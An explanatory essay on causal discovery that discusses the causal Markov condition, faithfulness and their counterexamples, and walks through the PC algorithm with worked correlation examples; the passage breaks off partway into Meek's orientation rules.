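Noise terms cannot be independent if an unmeasured variable affects two of them. So the condition is plausible only for a causally sufficient set of variables, one that includes every common cause of any two of its members.

Papineau's example shows what can go wrong when a set of variables is not causally sufficient. Suppose that weight and anxiety are uncorrelated, and that each is correlated with high blood pressure. If the set were causally sufficient, and assuming faithfulness, this pattern would imply that weight and anxiety both cause high blood pressure. But if social class affects both anxiety and blood pressure, and anxiety has no effect on blood pressure, the correlations among the three measured variables could be exactly the same. A campaign to lower blood pressure by treating anxiety would then fail.

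Researchers don't need to measure every cause. Intermediate steps can stay out of the graph, and a cause of only one variable becomes part of that variable's noise. Papineau considers this crucial in practice, because any quantity has an indefinite number of causes. But they do need all the common causes. If the two actors also share a draughty dressing room, their illnesses will remain correlated even on nights with good food. A common cause that somebody has measured crudely leaves a similar remainder. Fields differ over how serious the danger is: according to Papineau, epidemiologists and social scientists often think that a careful choice of variables can deal with it, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials. (Some discovery methods do without causal sufficiency and settle for weaker conclusions.)

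Hidden causes also make the condition difficult to refute. A hidden cause with enough states can reproduce any distribution, so a defender can answer any counterexample by supposing that an undiscovered cause of this kind exists. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Reichenbach's principle, taken by itself, as unfalsifiable. A good counterexample needs an independent reason to think there is no hidden cause.

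### Rising seas and mixed populations

Sober (2001), in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, describes a correlation that is hard to attribute to a common cause. Both quantities have risen over the past few centuries, so years with high seas in Venice tend to be years with expensive bread in Britain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sea is above some mark in 10% of the years of one century and 90% of the years of the next, that the same is true of bread prices, and that the two are independent within each century. Over the two centuries, each is high in half of the years. If they were independent overall, both would be high in 25% of years, but both are high in 41%.

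The standard reply is that these frequencies are not probabilities. Drawing balls from an urn reveals the proportion of black balls only if each draw is independent of the last and the contents stay the same. Sea levels change little from one year to the next and drift over time, so two hundred years are not two hundred independent draws from one distribution. To find the probabilities, we would have to rerun history many times and compare bread prices and sea levels in the same year of each run, say 1900. We would expect no correlation across those runs. Papineau makes the related reply that the laws in this case connect one year's bread price to the next year's, whereas the correlation is between two features of the same year.

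This defence, applied consistently, risks excluding many of the examples that made the principle attractive. An actor who is ill tonight will probably be ill tomorrow, and may be immune next month, so the theatre troupe's nights are not independent draws either. Sober also argues that a weaker principle, which avoids the original counterexample, fails too. He cites evidence from evolutionary biology, where species can resemble each other without having inherited the resemblance from a common ancestor. I don't count the Venetian case as a refutation of the condition, which is a claim about probabilities, but it shows that anyone who applies the condition to records over time must also assume that the records come from a stable distribution.

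Pooling different populations has the same effect without any passage of time. Suppose that 90% of the people in one town cycle to work and 90% own a dog, while both figures are 10% in another town of the same size. Cycling and dog ownership are unrelated within each town, but in the pooled data 41% of people do both, instead of the 25% expected if the two were independent. The problem is easy to fix here by adding the town as a variable, which then plays the part of a common cause.

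That remedy fails if the populations have different causal structures. Imagine that exercise improves mood in half of all people, while in the other half a good mood leads to exercise. In both halves, living near a gym encourages exercise and a win by the local football team improves mood. Each half satisfies the condition with its own graph:

gym → exercise → mood ← win

gym → exercise ← mood ← win

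A single graph for everybody would need arrows in both directions between exercise and mood, forming a loop. A graph without a loop can still fit the pooled data, but only with extra arrows that are wrong for everyone, such as one from the gym directly to mood. Adding a variable for the type of person does not remove the loop. The researcher has to split the data, which is possible only if something in the data distinguishes the two types. The condition still holds within each population, but the assumption that the sample has one causal structure fails.

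### Cartwright's factory

Nancy Cartwright gives a counterexample that does not depend on trends or mixtures. A factory makes a chemical for treating sewage by a genuinely indeterministic process. Each time the process starts, it produces the chemical with probability 0.8, and whenever it does, it also releases a pollutant. Given that the process has started, the chemical and the pollutant appear together with probability 0.8, whereas independence would require 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Neither causes the other, yet they remain dependent given their common cause.

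In structural equations, the chemical and the pollutant would share a noise term. The dispute is about what that term stands for. If it stands for a real event inside the plant, such as whether a reaction starts, then that event is a common cause missing from the graph, and adding it restores the condition. Cartwright stipulates that the process is indeterministic to exclude any such event, so that chance enters only as the two products appear.

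Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that how much this matters depends on the status of the condition. A coherent imaginary factory is enough to refute the condition if it is a conceptual truth about causes, but if it is a generalisation about the actual world, Glymour is entitled to ask for a real factory.

When a 2 kg brick falls on a sharp ridge and breaks in two, conservation of mass makes the weights of the pieces dependent. If one weighs 1.2 kg, the other must weigh 0.8 kg. In classical physics, the exact point of impact and the flaws in the brick determine both weights, so they are ordinary common causes and the condition holds. It would fail if the break were truly random, because controlling for earlier events would not make the two weights independent. The factory therefore does not show that the condition fails for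 everyday objects, but a researcher could still easily go wrong with one. Given only records of when the process started and what came out, a discovery method would find the chemical and the pollutant dependent whatever it controlled for, and would draw a false arrow between them.

### Quantum correlations

Some physical processes are random on many interpretations of physics, and here experimental data support the counterexample. Physicists can prepare pairs of photons so that, when each photon meets a polarising filter set at the same angle, either both pass or neither does. This happens even when the filters are so far apart that a signal between the two measurements would have to travel faster than light. Relativity is usually taken to rule out one measurement influencing the other, which leaves a common cause, presumably the state of the pair when it left the source.

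Conditional on that common cause, the two results should be independent. But two independent results can agree every time only if each is certain, so the common cause would have to determine in advance the pair's results at every angle.

In 1964 John Bell proved that no common cause of this kind can reproduce the predictions of quantum theory. A simple version of the argument uses filters at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Quantum theory predicts the results will differ for 25% of pairs when the filters are 30 degrees apart, and for 75% when 60 degrees apart. If the responses are settled in advance, a pair that responds differently at 0 and 60 degrees must also respond differently either at 0 and 30 or at 30 and 60. The results at 0 and 60 degrees could then differ for at most 25% + 25% = 50% of pairs. Experiments by Alain Aspect and colleagues in the early 1980s confirmed quantum theory's predictions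 for such correlations, as Papineau recounts.

The argument also assumes that the common cause is unconnected to the angles the experimenters choose, and that the angle of one filter does not affect the result at the other. Nobody can test these assumptions directly while the common cause is hidden, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not regard the correlations as strictly empirical evidence against Reichenbach's principle.

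Dropping a premise to keep the causal Markov condition creates another problem, which the physicists Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens worked out in 2015. Suppose, for example, that the angle of one filter influences the distant result. Experimenters cannot use the filters to send signals, so the influence has to cancel out exactly in the statistics. Wood and Spekkens proved that every causal model without loops that reproduces these correlations needs fine-tuning of this kind, which violates faithfulness. The two main assumptions of causal discovery, the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, therefore cannot both be true of entangled particles. This matters little for data on wages or blood pressure, because entanglement has no noticeable effect at that scale.

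### Interventions and experiments

One defence of the condition tries to derive it from the idea that we can use causes to change their effects. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that giving up the condition means giving up this view of causation. Their argument relies on modularity, the idea that each variable has its own mechanism, which we could in principle disrupt without disturbing the other mechanisms.

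Roughly, the argument starts from the assumption that neither X nor Y causes the other, but that they remain correlated when we hold all the direct causes of X fixed. Any remaining variation in X comes from its own noise, which directly affects nothing else and so works like a small intervention on X alone. If Y varies too, then intervening on X changes Y, so X causes Y, which contradicts the assumption.

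The factory is a good test of this reasoning. Once the process has started, the chemical still appears in only 80% of runs, and the pollutant appears with it. Yet pouring the chemical into its tank by hand would not produce any pollutant. In Cartwright's example, then, chance variation in the chemical does not act like an intervention on the chemical alone, so an argument that assumes it does cannot refute the example without further support. For that support, Hausman and Woodward (2004) argue in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* that violations of the condition would also violate widely shared expectations that correlations do not arise spontaneously, and that dependences with and without interventions are connected. Cartwright can accept that these expectations are common and reply that the factory is an exception.

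Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, makes two more direct objections: that the proof assumes any relation which passes a certain test is causal, rather than that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, and that the proof is invalid. Elsewhere Cartwright argues that there can be causation without modularity. For example, if one belt drives both the water pump and the alternator in a car, changing the pulley on the engine's shaft changes the speed of both, but the engine still causes each of them to turn.

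In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward acknowledged gaps in their original argument and rebuilt it, though some of Cartwright's criticisms did not persuade them. Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, found that the argument supports only something weaker than the condition, and that repairing it may add little insight. The remaining claim is that the condition holds if each variable has a separate source of variation that acts on it alone. That is close to the premise of independent noise terms. Scheines makes the connection explicit by interpreting noise terms as ideal interventions that nobody controls or observes. Such sources of variation exist in nature, and he gives the example of the moon, which moves the tides although no experimenter can move it.

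Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines argue more modestly that people already rely on the condition, perhaps without noticing, when they interpret experiments. If a coin toss decides which patients get a drug, and more of the treated patients recover, researchers conclude that the drug helped. Recovery cannot have influenced an earlier coin toss, and nothing influences both the coin and the patients' health, so the only explanation left is that the assignment affected recovery. This reasoning relies on Reichenbach's principle. If correlations could arise without any causal connection, even a perfect trial with millions of patients could not show that the drug helped.

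The argument is strong against anyone who trusts randomised trials but dismisses every inference from correlation to causation. However, it supports only part of the condition. Inference from a trial relies on the claim that correlated variables have some causal connection, but not on the further claim that conditioning on common causes makes their effects independent. Cartwright's factory violates only the further claim. She could randomise when the process starts, correctly conclude that starting it causes both the chemical and the pollutant, and still deny that the two are independent given the start.

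## What does faithfulness assume, and is it reasonable?

Under the causal Markov condition, missing arrows imply independences, but an arrow between two variables doesn't require them to be dependent. As Zhang and Spirtes explain in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, the complete graph, which has an arrow between every pair of variables, therefore fits any pattern of independences. For example, rain and a broken pipe both wet the pavement and are independent of each other, but the Markov condition alone allows an arrow from the rain to the pipe.

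Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, assumes that the data contain no conditional independences beyond those that the causal graph implies. Under both conditions, X and Y are independent given a set of variables if and only if that set d-separates them. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) sums up the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation". Under faithfulness, a single independence rules out the complete graph.

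A weaker rule, causal minimality, forbids only arrows that could be deleted without spoiling the fit. It works well if we already know the order of the variables, but every order has its own minimal graph. If we put the pavement first, then the rain, then the pipe, the minimal graph is the complete one, with arrows from the pavement to the rain and the pipe, and another from the rain to the pipe. No arrow can be deleted, because rain and the pipe are dependent once we know that the pavement is wet. This absurd graph satisfies minimality but violates faithfulness.

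### A strong effect with no correlation

In the earlier smoking example, the correlation between smoking (X) and disease (Y) was b + ac, where b is the effect of smoking and a and c are the effects of the common causes Z on smoking and on disease. Robins and colleagues also consider what happens when a = 0.9, b = 0.72 and c = −0.8. To make this concrete, let Z be wealth, in a society where rich people smoke more but are otherwise healthier:

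Z = noise

X = 0.9Z + noise

Y = 0.72X − 0.8Z + noise

The noise terms are independent and normal, and scaled so that each of the three variables has a variance of 1. An intervention that raises smoking by one unit raises disease by 0.72, which is a large effect. But the correlation between smoking and disease is 0.72 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 0.

Suppose wealth increases smoking with a coefficient of 0.9 and directly reduces disease with a coefficient of −0.8, while smoking increases disease with a coefficient of 0.72, all in standardized units. Smoking and disease are then uncorrelated, because 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. A researcher who assumes faithfulness and hasn't measured wealth will conclude that smoking doesn't cause disease. Measuring wealth leads to another wrong conclusion. Wealth correlates with smoking at 0.9 and with disease at about −0.15, and the partial correlation of smoking and disease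 given wealth is about 0.32. Smoking and disease are therefore independent overall but dependent given wealth, and the only graph faithful to these data is smoking → wealth ← disease. The equation wealth = 0.9 × smoking − 0.152 × disease + noise reproduces all three correlations exactly, so no amount of data would reveal the mistake, but knowing that wealth came first would.

The variables here are normal, so zero correlation is equivalent to independence. In general, faithfulness differs from "covariance-faithfulness", the corresponding assumption about partial correlations. Kugler and colleagues point out that neither assumption implies the other and that neither is testable, so they attribute the field's preference for faithfulness to convention.

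### Why exact cancellation looks unlikely

If the effect of smoking were 0.73 instead of 0.72, the correlation would be 0.01 and faithfulness would hold, though the correlation could easily go undetected in a small sample. Each choice of a, b and c is a point in three-dimensional space, and the points where b = −ac form a surface, which has no volume. So if the three numbers came from any smooth probability distribution, the probability of an exact cancellation would be zero.

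Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved in 1993 that the unfaithful parameter values also have measure zero for every causal graph with linear equations and normal noise. Christopher Meek proved the same for discrete variables in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, a 1995 paper whose online version is dated 2013. Each extra independence amounts to a polynomial equation in the parameters. Its solutions have no volume unless every point is a solution, and Meek rules this out by showing that every causal graph has at least one faithful choice of parameters.

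Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, removed the restriction to particular families of distributions. Volume has no natural counterpart in the space of all distributions, so they used a topological notion of rarity. They proved that, among the distributions that factorise according to a given graph, the faithful ones form an open and dense set. "Open" means that a faithful distribution stays faithful under any small enough change, and "dense" means that an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful distribution faithful. They measure change by the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Under a coarser measure, more closely tied to what statistical tests can detect, the set is no longer open unless one adds regularity assumptions.

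Another defence of faithfulness is that it favours simpler graphs. Zhang and Spirtes note that if a distribution is faithful to some causal graph, that graph is always simpler than the unfaithful graphs that fit equally well. In the smoking example, the faithful graph has two arrows and the true graph has three. Preferring the simpler graph avoids attributing an independence to coincidence, which is usually good policy. Robins and colleagues add that statisticians already rely on something like faithfulness whenever they drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is close to zero.

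### Systems that cancel by design

The measure-zero argument assumes that parameters take their values more or less at random. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers. A real number drawn at random would almost certainly be irrational, but we often meet rational numbers because we don't get our numbers that way.

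Andersen expects many violations of faithfulness in biology. Some sea slugs live in estuaries, where salinity varies with the tides and the seasons. A slug can seal its mantle against the water, and two ion pumps in its muscle cells together keep the balance of sodium and potassium steady. The salinity outside affects the cells in several ways, but within the animal's natural range it is independent of the salinity inside. Slugs with badly balanced pumps tended to die before reproducing, so evolution made the balanced parameter values common.

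People also design systems in which causal paths cancel. Weinberger reports that Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover argue that faithfulness will probably fail when a policymaker wants two paths to cancel. If a central bank perfectly offset the effect of every spending boom on inflation, spending and inflation would be uncorrelated, and an analyst who assumed faithfulness would conclude that spending doesn't affect inflation.

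Kennaway shows how extreme the effect can be by simulating a simple control system, much like a car's cruise control. The output O (the engine's push) and the disturbance D (hills and wind) add up to the controlled variable P (the speed). The controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the gap between P and a target. Kennaway held the target constant and let the disturbance vary randomly for 1,000 simulated seconds. He estimates that correlations below about 0.05 in such a run are indistinguishable from zero.

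| Pair | Causal connection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and speed | direct, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and speed | direct | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | only through speed | −0.999 |

The correlations are close to zero between variables with a direct causal connection and nearly perfect between variables without one. The output's rate of change is proportional to the error in the speed. Over a long period, a quantity that stays within bounds has zero correlation with its own rate of change, because it passes through any given level upwards about as often as downwards. The pattern doesn't depend on a special choice of parameters, and it persists when Kennaway varies them.

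One reply is that the speed and the output affect each other, so this system contains a loop and isn't a causal graph in the sense used here. Kennaway answers that all attempts to extend the methods to loops have made assumptions that exclude control systems. He argues that no extension that relies on faithfulness can succeed, because a controller's purpose is to destroy the correlations that the methods use.

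How much harm a cancellation does depends on its type. If the slug's regulation works, changing the salinity outside leaves the salinity inside unchanged, so a researcher who infers "no effect" will predict that intervention correctly. The researcher will be wrong only about other interventions, such as a drug that blocks one of the pumps. In the smoking example, the effect cancels against a common cause, so a researcher who infers "no effect" will wrongly predict that making people smoke more would not make them ill.

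### Independence without competing paths

Faithfulness can also fail along a single path, without two paths that happen to balance. Zhang and Spirtes discuss a story by the philosopher Michael McDermott, in which a right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left. The graph is bite → hand → explosion, where the middle variable has three values (right, left, and no press). The bite affects only which hand he uses, and the explosion depends only on whether he presses, so the bite makes no difference to the explosion. This independence arises because the middle variable combines two separate facts, so it is hard to dismiss as a numerical coincidence.

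Interactions can have the same effect. In an example that Zhang and Spirtes adapt from Pearl, someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings with probability 0.2 if they match and 0.8 if they don't. Whichever way the first coin lands, the bell rings with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the same is true of the second. The bell is therefore independent of each coin separately, though the two coins together predict it well. This is a noisy version of the logical "exclusive or". The independence requires fair coins, which are not unusual. If the first coin landed heads 60% of the time, the bell would ring with probability 0.44 when the second was heads and 0.56 when it was tails.

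Deterministic relations can also violate faithfulness. Suppose the temperature in Celsius affects both ice cream sales and electricity use, and the data also include the same temperature in Fahrenheit. Sales and electricity use are independent given the Fahrenheit column, because it contains the same information as the Celsius one. The graph doesn't imply this independence, since the Fahrenheit column is only an effect of the Celsius column and doesn't block the path between sales and electricity use. Boeken and colleagues give the general form of this example.

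Probability distributions over four variables can show 18,300 different patterns of conditional independence, according to a count by František Matúš and Milan Studený that Robins and colleagues cite. Causal graphs can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of these patterns, so faithfulness excludes the rest. The patterns aren't equally likely, however, so these numbers don't measure how often faithfulness fails. If the data come from a causal graph with no special numerical values, the pattern will be one that a causal graph can faithfully represent. But hidden causes and biased samples can produce patterns that no causal graph over the measured variables represents. Researchers have generalised the graphs to cover such cases, but the generalised graphs still represent only a small fraction of the patterns.

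### Which violations can be detected?

Faithfulness is a relation between a distribution and a graph that nobody knows, so researchers cannot test it directly. However, it implies something about the distribution alone, namely that at least one causal graph is faithful to it. Zhang and Spirtes call a violation detectable if no graph at all is faithful to the distribution, and undetectable if some wrong graph is. (They assume the Markov condition throughout.)

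The violation of faithfulness in the coin and bell example is detectable. Any two of the three variables are independent, so a faithful graph would have no arrows. But a graph without arrows implies that the coins remain independent once we know whether the bell rang, which is false. The violation in the smoking example is undetectable because the wrong graph, smoking → wealth ← disease, is faithful to the data.

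To say more generally which violations are detectable, Zhang and Spirtes separate out the two parts of faithfulness that discovery methods use:

- Adjacency-faithfulness says that if an arrow joins two variables, they are dependent given any set of the other variables. It justifies inferring a missing arrow from an independence.
- Orientation-faithfulness concerns three variables X, Y and Z in which X and Z are both joined to Y but not to each other. If Y is a collider, X and Z are dependent given any set that contains Y. If Y isn't a collider, they are dependent given any set that leaves Y out.

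If adjacency-faithfulness holds, every violation of orientation-faithfulness is detectable. The Markov condition guarantees that X and Z are independent given at least one set that excludes Y if Y is a collider, and at least one that includes Y if it isn't. Orientation-faithfulness therefore fails exactly when X and Z are independent given some set with Y and some set without it, and a researcher can check for this without knowing the graph. In the dog story, the bite and the explosion are independent both unconditionally and given the hand, so the violation is detectable.

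A standard method that stops at the first separating set it finds would infer a collider, bite → hand ← explosion, meaning that the explosion helps to determine which hand the terrorist uses. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2006), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, modified the method to check more sets and mark the triple as undecided if the results conflict. In their simulations, the modified method produced significantly fewer false arrowheads and almost as many true ones. The simulated data satisfied faithfulness, so the improvement probably came from catching near-violations.

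Some violations of adjacency-faithfulness can be detected from the data and others can't. Birth control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood, and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. Suppose the two effects cancel exactly. If researchers measure the pill, the chemical, pregnancy and thrombosis, the cancellation violates only orientation-faithfulness, and they can detect it. If they leave out the chemical, the three remaining variables form a triangle in the true graph, each joined to the other two. The data are then faithful to a wrong graph, pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis, so the violation can't be detected. Measuring blood flow as a variable between pregnancy and thrombosis would break up the triangle and make the violation detectable again.

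This is an instance of a theorem by Zhang and Spirtes. Given the Markov condition and causal minimality, faithfulness can be violated undetectably only if three variables are all joined to one another and some kind of cancellation occurs among them. The assumption that this never happens is called triangle-faithfulness. Sparse graphs contain few triangles, so there are few places where such violations can occur.

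By the theorem, the dog story is a detectable violation of faithfulness, and so is a thermostat if we represent the furnace and the temperature by separate variables at each moment. The arguments from coincidence and simplicity support the undetectable part of faithfulness. Researchers don't need to assume the detectable part, because they can test it against the data.

Andersen thinks the thermostat is too simple to represent evolved regulation. I think her objection is strongest when the intermediate variables are missing from the data. Someone who records only the salinity inside and outside a slug will see two independent variables, with nothing to suggest a violation. Andersen also points out that how researchers take measurements can produce apparent violations in systems where the balance isn't exact, and that nobody can tell these from genuine ones without already knowing the graph.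 According to *When Dependence Disappears*, the structure of nonlinear dynamical systems tends to produce dependences too weak to detect in finite samples.

### Weaker rules

If faithfulness is too strong, we might replace it with a milder simplicity assumption, that the true graph satisfies the Markov condition with the smallest possible number of arrows. Unlike a faithful graph, a sparsest graph always exists. The assumption is useful if all the sparsest graphs belong to the same equivalence class.

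With all four variables in the pill example, this rule finds the right class despite the cancellation, because the true graph has four arrows and any graph outside its class that satisfies the Markov condition has at least five. In the dog story the rule cannot choose between the chain and the collider, because both have two arrows. In the smoking example it chooses the wrong graph, as would any rule that favours fewer arrows.

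Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2024), in *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning*, place the rule in a hierarchy. If the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness hold, the true graph is a sparsest Markov graph. Any sparsest Markov graph is Pearl-minimal, meaning that no other graph implies all the same independences plus others that hold in the data. Pearl-minimal graphs are also causally minimal. Teh and colleagues prove that for methods whose output satisfies any of these notions of minimality, the weakest condition that guarantees a correct answer is that the true graph is a sparsest Markov graph and every other sparsest Markov graph is equivalent to it. Pearl-minimality is too weak to replace faithfulness without something more, such as background knowledge.

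Weaker assumptions have practical drawbacks. According to the abstract of *The three faces of faithfulness*, assuming faithfulness makes algorithms faster and reliable at smaller sample sizes, as well as supporting their conclusions in principle. Hourican and Quax (2026), in *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness*, measured some of these drawbacks on interactions like the one between the coins and the bell. Most methods delete the link between each coin and the bell because the two are independent when tested as a pair.

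Hourican and Quax first modified a standard kind of search at the two stages where it can lose such a link. They tested the changes on 20 simulated samples of 10,000 rows each, with two coins, a bell and an effect of the bell as the variables. Neither change alone recovered both links in any sample, but the two together recovered both in all 20. The second change also added an average of about one false link per sample.

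Finding the links doesn't show which variable is the effect. Any two of the three variables are independent and any two together predict the third, so three collider graphs, each with a different variable as the effect, fit equally well. Hourican and Quax's other method therefore returns a list of graphs. When the noise reversed the outcome 10% of the time, the list contained all three colliders in 42 of 50 samples. At 49%, where almost no signal remains, it did so in 12.

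On an ordinary chain that satisfies faithfulness, the list method included every correct graph in 42 of 50 samples, while a standard method did so in 49. The list method also scaled badly. With eight variables, it finished every search but returned an empty list in 149 of 200 cases, and none of its 400 searches with twelve or twenty variables had finished when the researchers stopped them. Assuming a weaker form of faithfulness is currently workable for a handful of variables, but a genetic study may contain tens of thousands.

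### Why give up on the unfaithful cases?

No method can test the undetectable part of faithfulness, so the question is whether researchers have some other reason to assume it. The measure-zero argument is an incomplete reason, even if we accept that parameters vary smoothly.

Lin (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, explains the gap with three yes-or-no variables and two candidate graphs. One is the complete graph, in which Y causes Z, and the other is the collider X → Y ← Z. Lin fixes most of the probabilities, leaving three free numbers between 0 and 1. Under the complete graph they can take any values, so the models fill a cube. The collider requires X and Z to be independent, which restricts the numbers to a flat slice through the cube. Each point on the slice therefore stands for two models with the same distribution, one faithful (the collider) and one unfaithful (the complete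 graph).

In one such pair, Z is 0 with probability 30%. Forcing Y to be 0 would raise this to 62.5% under the complete graph and leave it unchanged under the collider. Both models imply the same distribution of observational data, so any method that is reliable in one must be unreliable in the other. Standard methods fail in the unfaithful model of every pair. A different method could succeed in the unfaithful model of one pair and fail in the faithful one. It would also fail only on a set of measure zero, so the measure-zero argument gives no reason to prefer the standard choice.

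Lin and Zhang (2020), in *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption*, supply a reason. No method converges to the right equivalence class for every causal model, so they ask what the best achievable kind of convergence is. Among the kinds they consider, it combines three requirements:

- The method converges almost everywhere, failing only on a topologically negligible set of models.
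- No other method converges in all the same models and some more besides.
- Once the sample is large enough for a low error rate in one of the models where the method converges, the error rate also stays low in slightly different models with the same graph.

Some methods meet all three, and Lin and Zhang prove that any such method converges to the truth in every faithful model. Their proof does not assume that the true model is faithful.

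Lin's cube shows why. Suppose a method succeeds in an unfaithful model on the slice. By the third requirement, it must also succeed in nearby models with the complete graph, including those on a small patch of the slice around that point. Each model on the patch has a collider twin with the same distribution, and the method fails in all of these twins. The patch is a negligible part of the cube but not of the collider models, which lie only on the slice, so the method breaks the first requirement. A method that meets the first and third requirements therefore can't succeed anywhere on the slice under the complete graph, and the second requirement means it must succeed everywhere else.

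The theorem covers categorical variables and independent observations from a single distribution. It guarantees convergence in the limit but doesn't establish how much data a researcher needs. It gives a reason to prefer certain methods, but that reason is not evidence that the true model is faithful. Someone who knows nothing about a system beyond the data has a good reason to use a method that succeeds in all the faithful models. But an engineer who knows that the data come from a thermostat has specific evidence that the true model is unfaithful, and the theorem gives her no reason to ignore that evidence.

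## How do the Pearl and Spirtes-Glymour-Scheines procedures find arrows?

The theorem about equivalent graphs nearly provides a procedure for finding causes. Under the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency, the argument behind it shows how to find the skeleton and the unshielded colliders from the sets of variables that make pairs independent when we condition on them. Groups at Los Angeles and Carnegie Mellon, working in parallel between 1990 and 1993, turned this into an organised search.

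### Two research programmes

Verma and Pearl ended their 1990 paper on equivalence with a three-step "recovery algorithm", and Pearl and Verma published a fuller version in 1991 as the inductive causation (IC) procedure. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines described the SGS algorithm, named after their initials, in 1990, and a much faster version called PC (for Peter and Clark) in 1991. The groups read each other's work. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines credit Pearl's 1988 book with showing them the general connection between conditional independence and causal structure. Verma and Pearl thank Glymour for posing the problem of equivalence between graphs with hidden variables.

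The two groups had different aims. Pearl and Verma, who came from artificial intelligence, wanted to define causation without reference to time. They call C a genuine cause of E if an arrow runs from C to E in every minimal pattern that fits the distribution, and a potential cause if some of these patterns contain that arrow and none contains the reverse arrow. In *A Theory of Inferred Causation*, Pearl (2013) places the project in a philosophical tradition that goes back to Hume.

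Spirtes and his colleagues presented their book as a return to the view of Udny Yule, who hoped to infer causal influences from samples. Ronald Fisher later persuaded most statisticians that this takes a randomised experiment. Spirtes and his colleagues found it very odd that statisticians tell their audience that causal uses of statistical methods are unwarranted, when their discipline depends on those uses. They also criticised existing programs for fitting causal models, such as LISREL, for returning one model and ignoring others that fit equally well. They supported their alternative with proofs and simulations, and wrote a program, TETRAD II, which they said could handle a hundred or more variables if the causal relations were sparse enough and the sample large enough.

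The two groups also defend faithfulness differently. Spirtes and colleagues adopt it as an axiom. Besides the measure-zero argument, they appeal to practice: nearly every causal model they found in the social sciences satisfies it, and researchers treat a violation as an objection to a model. This is a good reply to a modeller who objects, because it shows what modellers already assume, but it is weak evidence about the systems themselves. Pearl begins with a preference for minimal models and adds the assumption of stability. An independence that the graph implies survives any change in the strengths of the influences, whereas a coincidental cancellation disappears as soon as one of them shifts. The sea slug is a difficult case for this argument, because evolution has made its cancellation stable too.

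Verma and Pearl's definition of a genuine cause still applies when no graph is faithful to the distribution, because there are always minimal patterns to compare. But the only method they knew for finding genuine causes in such cases was to enumerate the patterns. When some graph is faithful, there is only one minimal pattern, and the two programmes give the same result.

### The PC algorithm

PC takes a list of judgements about which variables are independent given which others, and returns a graph with arrows and plain lines. It has four steps.

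1. Join every pair of variables with a plain line.
2. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent. Then delete the line between any two that are independent given one other variable, then given two, and so on. The variables held fixed must all be current neighbours of one member of the pair. For each deleted line, record the set that separated the pair.
3. Wherever X and Y are both joined to Z but not to each other, draw X → Z ← Y if Z is not in the set that separated X and Y.
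4. Put an arrowhead on any remaining line that can point only one way.

Suppose X1 is rain, X2 the leakage from a pipe, X3 the wetness of the pavement and X4 the number of falls. The true graph is X1 → X3 ← X2 with X3 → X4, the influences are linear and the noise is normal. The correlations are r12 = 0, r13 = r23 = 0.6, r34 = 0.8 and r14 = r24 = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. PC's only input is these six correlations.

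Only r12 is zero, so PC first deletes the line between X1 and X2 and records the empty set as the set that separates them. Next it tests the remaining pairs with one variable held fixed. The partial correlation of X1 and X4 given X3 has the numerator 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so PC deletes the line between them, and it deletes the line between X2 and X4 for the same reason. No test gives zero for the other three lines, so PC keeps them. X1 and X3, for example, have a partial correlation of 0.41 given X4, 0.75 given X2 and 0.61 given both.

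X1 and X2 are both joined to X3 but not to each other, and the set that separated them was empty, so it did not contain X3. PC therefore draws X1 → X3 ← X2. The partial correlation of X1 and X2 given X3 is about −0.56, as in the earlier collider, which confirms this. (Verma and Pearl's 1990 procedure runs this test, while PC relies on the recorded set.) X3 did separate X1 from X4, so it is not a collider between them. Since the arrow from X1 points into X3, the line between X3 and X4 must point toward X4. PC has found all three arrows, including the one from wet pavements to falls, without an experiment or any information about time.

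For comparison, suppose the variables form a plain chain, X1 → X2 → X3 → X4, with correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 along its arrows. Multiplying along the chain gives the other correlations, r13 = 0.36, r24 = 0.48 and r14 = 0.288.

| Step | X1 → X3 ← X2, X3 → X4 | X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | six lines | six lines |
| Nothing held fixed | X1–X2 deleted | no deletions |
| One variable held fixed | X1–X4 and X2–X4 deleted, given X3 | X1–X3 and X1–X4 deleted, given X2; X2–X4 deleted, given X3 |
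| Colliders | X1 → X3 ← X2 | none |
| Remaining lines | X3 → X4 | nothing to orient |
| Result | three arrows | three plain lines |

In the chain, the middle variable of each triple is in the separating set, so PC finds no colliders. The last step needs an existing arrow to add more, so it adds none. PC correctly reports three lines without arrows, because the equivalence class has four members and each line points one way in some of them and the other way in the rest.

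### Meek's rules

A line can point only one way if the other direction would create a new unshielded collider or a loop. Meek (2013), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, another paper from 1995, reduced this principle to a few local rules:

- If A → B, B is joined to C by a plain line, and A and C are not joined, then B → C. The opposite arrow would create a collider at B.
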